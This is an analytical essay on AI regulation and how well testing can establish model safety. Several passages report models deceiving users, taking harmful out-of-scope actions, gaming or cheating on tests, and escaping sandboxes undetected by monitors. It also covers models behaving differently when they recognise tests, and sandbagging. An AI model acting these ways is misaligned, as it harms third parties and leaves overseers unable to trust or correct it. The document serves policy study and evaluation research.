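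Even these limits are too low if the runs aren't independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios, each in 100 slightly different wordings, and the wording hardly ever changes the outcome. The testers then learn little more than they would from 100 tests, so the limit rises to about 3 in 100, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

Failures in real use also come in clusters. Attackers, unlike ordinary customers, look for ways past the safeguards. If the safeguards fail at random in 3 of every 10,000 attempts, someone who writes a script to make 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. That person can then post the successful prompt online for thousands of others to copy. A change to the product can also cause a cluster, as the new payment service did in the invented example of the office agent.

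### Problems that tests have caught

The best recent evidence for testing is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the original Wall Street Journal article, describes two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

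OpenAI probably gave something up by dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference.

The tests could support the decision because OpenAI only needed to know that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in similar tests, not how often it would deceive people in ordinary use. Deciding how much deception or overreach is too much is harder. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding laziness. A model that asked permission at every step would seldom exceed its instructions but would be of little use. Tests can measure both tendencies, but someone still has to decide how to balance them.

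Tests can also suggest a remedy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside its task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that anything they had not listed was out of bounds, it completed the attack much less often.

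AISI found a similar problem in Anthropic's Mythos 5 by accident. It had challenged the model to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

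If a failure occurs in one run in five under the right conditions, ten such runs have about a 90% chance of catching it. But the incident happened in July, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to its trusted organisations. Anthropic had already noted in its assessment of the model that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Incidents of this kind still made the company less confident in its judgment, and it gave this increased uncertainty as the reason for rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low" when it released Mythos 5.1.

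### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. This assumption is doubtful because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, UK AISI ran an early version of the model through simulated tasks. The institute reported on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of the runs. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, also covers this result.

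The 96% figure comes from one test of one early version of Mythos 5.2. A model can consider that it might be under evaluation without believing it, and the figure doesn't measure whether the model behaved differently as a result. If the model wondered about evaluations just as often in ordinary use, wondering would not help it tell when it could misbehave unobserved.

OpenAI has compared tests with real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six of the company's models, working as agents, heeded warnings they came across during a task, then examined comparable situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57%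 to 84% of test runs but in only 5% to 24% of real cases. The models could therefore tell the two apart fairly well, though not perfectly.

All six models did worse when they suspected a test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, although one would expect the opposite. This is probably because they often misjudged what the test was for. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A model on guard against planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one of them.

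Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised their scores substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered their scores. The tests only approximately matched real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample. But the experiment is better evidence than the simple comparison, because the researchers changed one thing and the result moved in the direction they expected.

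The bias can also make a model look safer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the chart covers a single environment. The result may also be compatible with OpenAI's, since the added line hints at what the benchmark measures as well as revealing that there is one.

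The size and direction of the error in a test score depend on the model's prediction of what the testers want. That prediction may differ between models and between tests, so a regulator can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each.

### Thoughts that a model does not write down

Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test misses those in which it infers that it may be in a test but doesn't write that down. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them show their working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had solved only problems that would take six minutes.

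Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal states. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Its main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices differed from the ones the model would otherwise have made. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audits made Mythos 5.2 look better or worse than it is.

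Researchers can estimate how much test awareness affects results by suppressing the internal signals associated with it and rerunning the tests. Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model became more willing to help people misuse it, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with the signals suppressed, it behaved better than two older Claude models did without suppression. Test awareness had therefore made Mythos Preview seem less willing to help with misuse than it was, but it didn't explain all of the improvement over the older models.

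A capability test can understate what a model can do if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model might hide a dangerous ability to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct a model to sandbag. By contrast, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that a test score may overstate a model's skill if it includes cheating. AISI found that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of cybersecurity test runs, for example by searching the internet for the answer.

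The Mythos 5 incident is a good reason not to dismiss bad behaviour in tests on the grounds that the model knew nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. There is no similar reason to trust good behaviour from a model that suspects a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in the recreated incident because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation.

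Developers are trying to make their tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic builds scenarios from real internal transcripts, and OpenAI replays anonymised conversations. But an inconsistency in one simulated tool's response can reveal the test, and Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to search for faults. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats these methods as complements to fixed tests because each method misses some problems. The agents, for instance, can find a rare fault but can't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

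### The case against behavioural assurance

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that better tests of this kind cannot solve the problem. The 2024 paper on affirmative safety had already pointed out that a model with hidden behaviours can look the same in tests as one without them, and Seth and Sankarapu apply this point to existing laws and guidelines. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or the evidence doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it.

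They don't reject behavioural tests altogether. How much a test can establish depends on the claim:

| Claim about a model | What behavioural tests can establish |
|---|---|
| It can do something dangerous | A clear demonstration is enough |
| Its bias or error rate on specified tasks is below a limit | Usually enough, if the tests resemble the tasks |
| It cannot do something catastrophic | Not enough, since better prompts or tools may reveal the ability |
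| It has no hidden objective | Not enough, since the model may conceal it |
| It does not deceive people | Not enough, for the same reason |

The paper describes an "audit gap" between the evidence that 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents seem to presume and the access that independent testers usually get. These testers can generally prompt a model and read its answers, and they can sometimes read the developer's documents. They seldom get the model's weights or its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it works.

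This part of the paper is weaker than the logical argument, because it depends on how one reads each law. The paper gives California's SB 53 its worst rating for verification, but SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law and doesn't make developers prove that a model has no hidden objective. The paper also lists civil penalties among the provisions that California dropped after the veto of SB 1047, although SB 53 does contain fines. The gap the paper describes would be widest under a law that required developers to show that their models are safe, and no American state has passed one.

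They would remedy this by adding evidence from inside the model to existing voluntary testing agreements. One method is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, such as one that accompanies a lie. Another is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run into another and see whether the behaviour changes. A change is evidence that this part of the model helps cause the behaviour. Testers could also compare the model's internals before and after a stage of training to see what changed.

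Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 1 in every 1,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them would correctly flag 950 out of a million responses and wrongly flag 9,990, so fewer than one in ten flags would be correct. Investigators would need another way to tell which flags were correct. Because a probe learns from known examples of deception, it may also miss unfamiliar kinds.

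The paper acknowledges that interpretability can't yet close the gap by itself, and proposes a pilot before any legal mandate. Internal evidence would help by making it harder for a model to hide something, but a clean probe result wouldn't prove that nothing is there.

### What weak tests mean for each position

Test recognition most directly weakens approval regulation. If a model recognises the tests, an agency can't use clean results to certify that the model's risk is very low, even in a safety case that divides the claim into steps. The agency can still reject models when tests find faults, much as OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. A legal requirement to pass would also give developers a stronger reason to train for the tests, and a model could learn to pass them without becoming safer.

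Liability also depends on tests, though supporters of ex post enforcement might point out that a court can examine an injury that actually happened. Compulsory insurance and Weil's punitive damages both require an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If nobody knows how to detect a hidden objective, developers in the EU can also more easily use the defence for undiscoverable defects.

Evidence-led rules lose their early warning when tests miss dangerous models. The two experts described earlier could support the same if-then rule on models that help novices make pathogens, although one put the chance of such a model at 50% and the other at 1%. Suppose the model is now ready and the test finds nothing. If the test catches 95% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, the first expert should lower her estimate from 50% to about 5%. If sandbagging and poor prompts mean it catches only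 60%, she should lower it to about 29%. The rule isn't triggered in either case, but in the second she has good reason to want the model kept off the market.

The agency also has to decide in advance which test result would trigger the rule. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety assessment for Mythos 5.2, thezvi complains that scores on the biology tests keep rising while the company concludes each time that they aren't yet high enough for its next threshold. Thezvi accepts the conclusion for this model but asks what score would have changed it. An agency that can't name that score may keep raising the threshold as results approach it.

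An evidence-led regulator could put less weight on tests and watch models more closely after release, but monitoring also has weaknesses. AISI instructed models to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so a regulator that relied on such a monitor would miss mainly the simpler escapes and could not conclude from a low number of alarms that few escapes had happened.

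## Does the evidence come in time?

Regulators who wait for evidence can prevent a harm only if the evidence comes before the harm does. Tests may miss a dangerous model before release, and monitors may miss what it does afterwards, so regulators might not learn of a danger until it has caused a disaster. Critics add that some companies profit from the delay and so have an interest in prolonging it.

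### The charge of delay

AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell set out the main criticism in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They consider evidence indispensable to policy, but they object to postponing rules on transparency and accountability because nobody has yet demonstrated the danger. Those rules would produce much of the missing evidence, so a government that insists on having it first may never get it.

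Many of the paper's examples come from American politics. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk. The paper also discusses the 2024 statement by Bommasani and colleagues, but warns against treating all these people as a single camp.

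Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could learn little from it. Some harms are also harder to measure. A tester can easily notice a model insulting an ethnic group, but may miss subtler prejudice in how it describes people. And there is no record of the kinds of disaster that have never happened. A policy that follows the existing evidence will therefore tend to neglect dangers that are hidden, hard to measure or new.

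They also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The paper prints these statements beside an extract from Lofgren's letter, with the names and subjects removed, so that readers can try to guess which is about AI. It also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's campaign of denial and later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

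The resemblance is uncomfortable but proves less than the paper suggests. By 1965, large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, so tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence. Nobody has comparable data on epidemics engineered with AI. People also remember tobacco and climate change because the warnings were right. Someone who asked for proof of a danger that turned out to be imaginary would have used much the same words. A better test of whether a demand for evidence is sincere is whether the person making it also supports collecting that evidence.

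### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that a poor understanding of AI can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from making developers keep and share records.

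They list 15 goals for such rules. One is a government institute that studies risks and evaluates models. The table groups the other 14 by what they would help a government find out.

| What the government wants to know | What the law could require or provide |
|---|---|
| Which frontier models exist | Registration, even of models that only the developer uses; records of computing power |
| What a model is for and how dangerous it may be | A description of its intended uses and behaviour; the developer's own risk assessment; an independent one |
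| How the developer controls the danger | Plans for reducing risks; a description of security measures; documented procedures for shutting a model down |
| What happens after release | Regular monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether the developer's account is reliable | Full documents for the authorities and redacted ones for the public; protection for whistleblowers; a power for courts to compare a developer's records with those of its competitors |

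Comparing developers' records in court helps with a problem with liability discussed earlier, that a developer may avoid writing down what it knows. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can help the other side in a lawsuit. But if the law makes every developer document its risks, saying nothing is no longer safe, because a developer with thin records will look careless beside its competitors. This should work well for risks that developers already recognise. It gives them less reason to search for unfamiliar ones, since their competitors' records wouldn't mention those either.

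By the paper's count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and partly adopted five. The US had adopted only one, the government institute. State laws have since added incident reports, published safety frameworks and some protection for whistleblowers. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require regular reports on how people use a model after its release.

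The authors expect two objections. Developers may find the requirements burdensome, but the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding of them, such as assessing risks. Critics may also fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. The authors reply that any such laws would come about because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't avoid learning about the products it uses.

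They are less convincing on which developers to cover. They defend using cost or computing power thresholds to decide who must follow process rules, because the worst result they foresee is that a few companies do unnecessary paperwork. But a government that registers only expensive models will gather no evidence about dangerous ones that were cheap to train, and may take that lack of evidence as reassurance.

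### How advocates of evidence-based policy reply

Bommasani and colleagues could reply that they had already expressed sympathy for transparency requirements in their 2024 statement, so the critics overstate the disagreement. Casper and colleagues object that the statement gave regulators no specific role in collecting the evidence and that its milestones were too vague. One milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, but they point out that a public database of such risks already existed.

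They also noted that five of the statement's seventeen authors, including Stoica, had ties to technology companies that it did not disclose. The statement later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The statement should have disclosed these ties, but they don't show that its argument was wrong.

Later work by advocates has moved closer to the critics' position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that randomised trials can often be required in medicine, but that the science of evaluating AI is too immature for a similar standard. It therefore accepts several kinds of evidence and recommends "evidence-generating policy". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, also calls for policymakers to require more reporting from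 frontier developers.

Both sides therefore support making developers produce evidence, but they have not settled whether a government should keep a particular model off the market while that evidence is missing. The distinction between process and substantive rules doesn't answer this. Refusing release is clearly substantive, and even the critics accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules.

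### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The timing problem is much older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early years of the car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unsurfaced roads. By the time congestion and exhaust fumes had become serious, whole cities depended on cars.

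Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Radical optionality applies a similar idea to AI.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" specific to general-purpose AI. The systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend a policy. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, so it probably could not have recommended one without losing some of them.

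The two dilemmas differ in what a government loses by waiting. In Collingridge's dilemma, it mainly loses control of the technology as society comes to depend on it. In the evidence dilemma, people may also suffer serious harm in the meantime. Either loss can happen quickly with AI. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model before anybody depends on it.

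### When a limited release is worth the risk

One response to both dilemmas is to release a model to a few users first and learn from what happens. Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being safe, in which case releasing it is worth 10 units to society. If it is dangerous, releasing it to everyone costs 400 units. The expected value of full release is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10.5.

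Keeping the model off the market is worth zero, so it is better than full release, even though the model is probably safe.

Now suppose the developer first offers the model to 10% of its users. If the model is safe, the delay reduces its value from 10 to 8. If it is dangerous, the trial causes a tenth of the full harm, or 40 units. The trial reveals the danger 80% of the time, and the developer then withdraws the model. The other 20% of the time, the developer notices nothing, releases the model to everyone and causes the full 400. The expected value of the trial is

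0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 400) = 2.0.

The trial is therefore better than both full release and no release. This depends on the harm growing with the number of users. If one person can cause the whole loss by misusing the model during the trial, detecting the danger afterwards saves nothing:

0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 400 = −12.4.

This is worse than releasing the model to everyone immediately, because the trial delays the benefits and prevents none of the harm.

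A test that exposes no users to the model avoids this problem. Suppose it costs the same delay and also catches 80% of dangerous models:

| Option | Harm grows with the number of users | One misuse causes the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 |
| Full release | −10.5 | −10.5 |
| Trial on 10% of users | +2.0 | −12.4 |
| Test before release | +3.6 | +3.6 |

The test is worth having only if it catches more than 62% of dangerous models, because below that the developer would do better not to release the model at all. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which is a reason to doubt that tests for hidden dangers are this reliable.

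Most real dangers fall between the two columns. Suppose a dangerous model has some chance of causing the whole loss during the trial, and otherwise behaves as in the first column. The trial is then better than no release as long as that chance is below about 14%. Before allowing a trial of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, officials would therefore need reason to think the participants were very unlikely to misuse it.

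### A cyber range that lasted one test

The UK's AISI recently found that a warning can quickly go out of date. It tests whether models can carry out complete cyberattacks on simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges, and the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

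AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 independent runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed more than 77% of the time under the same conditions.

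Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes those conditions. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that blocks attacks on individual computers. The models started on a machine with access to the network but no login details. They had to obtain a stored form of the password for the main administrator account in the research network. AISI gave them this goal and no hints, and had not planted a weakness for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

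Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, and AISI did not measure how much they could have achieved with a human expert's help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable judgment of the models' skill, but it doesn't follow that they would do at least as well against a real company with a good security team.

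The results are discouraging for a regulator that hopes to see danger increase gradually. If success on Zero Energy had triggered a stricter rule, the regulator would have seen no successes from GPT-5.6 Sol, then success on every attempt the next model finished. The jump was so abrupt partly because the test is pass or fail. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and the model has to get all of them right. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes about 1% of attacks, while one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 82%.

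*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, fits this explanation. On separate, smaller tasks, GPT-6 Astra was only somewhat better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average success rate was 100% to Sol's 94% in simulated network attacks, and 100% to 85% in finding and exploiting software flaws. A regulator that recorded progress on individual steps would have had some warning. But Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's evaluation used different targets, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but AISI's would have surprised an agency that had relied on Irregular's.

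Forecasts did not give enough warning either. AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need for them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that projection too. At the February rate, the length would more than double in the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy, and grow about 26-fold in the 22 months between the forged log and the first Illinois report in the earlier example.

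### Whether the warning came early enough

Some of the evidence did arrive before release. While still preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. A model can meet this threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI delayed public access and added internal containment measures. OpenAI unveiled the model on 3 September, almost three months before AISI published its results.

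OpenAI was cautious here because it could not rule out the danger, and it did not wait for proof. An if-then rule can work the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar choice in 2025, when several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This kind of trigger moves the burden of proof closer to that of affirmative safety, while still letting a developer release the model with better protection. The drawback is that developers may eventually be unable to rule out danger for any frontier model, and the rule would then no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest.

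AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. Anyone inside the government who saw the results promptly had a few days to act on them. The public learned the result about two weeks after the launch, too late for a hospital to strengthen its network before the model was released.

The warning may be more useful later, when other developers publish the weights of similar models. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who expects open models to match the cyber abilities of the Astra models during 2027. He bases this on AISI's finding that open models are four to six months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. A government that learns of a danger from a closed model therefore has perhaps half a year before people can obtain a similar model without enforceable safeguards. That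 may be enough time to use an existing power, but a legislature would struggle to pass a new law in that time.

### Resilience and the speed of institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that AI's effects will arrive as quickly as its capabilities. They expect models to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they think how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years.

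Kapoor and colleagues criticise two opposite views. One is that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to make the technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but oppose making the status quo a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

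If they are right, evidence-led regulators have more time than the cyber range suggests. A hospital that adopts an AI diagnosis system will probably try it in one department first, so a regulator can study the errors before other hospitals follow. The same applies to many harms that spread only as fast as organisations adopt AI.

The argument works less well for cyberattacks. A criminal gang can start using a new model on the day it comes out, without a procurement committee or staff training. The victim is usually slower, and may need months to replace an old server. AISI notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, in a passage quoted by Mathur, that attackers would still have to get into a network and then avoid or outpace its defenders. How hard that is depends on the defences, which are poor in many organisations.

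Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents attempt original AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Breaking into a network requires open-ended methods, and AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses and build their own tools to do it. But the result is easy to check, because a password either works or doesn't. Models may therefore improve fastest at tasks such as cyberattacks, and more slowly at reorganising a company to resist them.

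The essay's other main claim is that resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence against AI risks. It predicts that highly capable models will remain widely available, and so argues for protection that works even when a model is misaligned or in the wrong hands. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks, along with policies that reduce uncertainty. It warns that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology with problems such as inequality.

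Resilience is attractive because a government can start building it without knowing which model is dangerous. In the invented example, full release was a bad choice because a dangerous model would cause society a loss of 400 units. If better defences reduced that loss to below 190, full release would be worth more than no release, even if nobody had learned anything new about the model. The cost of the defences would offset some of this gain, but they would also protect people from other models and from human attackers.

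The NCSC's response to Zero Energy is mostly advice of this kind. Haigh told organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, fix known flaws within hours instead of days, protect administrator accounts, and keep tested backups. He also advised replacing old systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor. He acknowledged none of this is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

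The advice is old, so a lack of evidence can't be the main reason organisations haven't followed it. Security costs money every year and its benefits are invisible when it works, so a company may put it off even after a clear warning. Governments could require hospitals and power companies to take the most important measures, which would be ex ante regulation of the potential victims instead of the AI developers. This approach is less useful against other dangers. A hospital can restore its files from a backup within days, but protecting a population from a new pathogen may require a vaccine that doesn't exist yet.

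## Who produces the evidence

Approval, liability and evidence-led rules all depend on information that developers hold. An agency reviewing a model needs to know how the company trained it and which tests it failed. A family suing over a death needs the chat logs and any internal warnings. An authority that adjusts its rules to the rate of harm needs to know how many tasks the model carried out, which usually only the company can count. Outsiders also can't see how a company uses its unreleased models. Under each approach, a government has to decide when to rely on the developer's account and who should check it.

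### Four sources of evidence

Evidence about a frontier model can come from its developer, a government institute, a private verifier with a government licence, or an outside researcher.

| Producer | Access | Expertise | Funding | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including weights, training records and customers' use | Knows its own model best | Sales and investors | Profits from release and chooses what to publish |
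| Government institute | What companies agree to share, unless a law requires more; sometimes classified intelligence | Strong on national security, but struggles to match industry pay | Taxes | Political pressure; may avoid offending companies whose cooperation it needs |
| Licensed private verifier | Internal records and staff, if the law or a contract provides for it | Can specialise and pay market salaries | Usually fees from the developer | Wants to keep its client |
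| Outside researcher | The public product, or published weights | Varies widely | Universities, grants or an employer | May want publicity or a job at the developer, or may work for a competitor |

A tester's conflict of interest matters more when it reports that a model is safe than when it reports a flaw. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could repeat what they had done, so nobody had to trust Amazon. A report that a model is safe is much harder to check, because readers have to trust that the testers had enough access, tried hard and did not leave out an unfavorable result. Developers sometimes act on bad findings about their own products, as OpenAI did when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public can't tell how often they fail to do so.

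Government institutes have less reason to favour a release, but they need money and access. Sexton thinks the budget of CAISI, the US testing office, is far too small. A bill that two House members drafted in June would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Extra money would pay for more staff and computing power, but CAISI would still need companies' permission to see most of what it tests unless Congress also gave it a right of access.

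### Have developers weakened their safety frameworks?

Developers also write many of the standards they use to judge their models. Critics accuse several developers of loosening their safety frameworks as competition has increased. OpenAI's framework is a useful case because the company published both the original and the revised version.

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "medium" or lower in every category. The April 2025 revision tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would deal with through its usage rules and its instructions for how models should behave. The framework itself would therefore no longer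 bar the release of a model that was exceptionally good at changing people's minds. In OpenAI's 2024 assessment of GPT-4o, the model scored above "low" only in persuasion.

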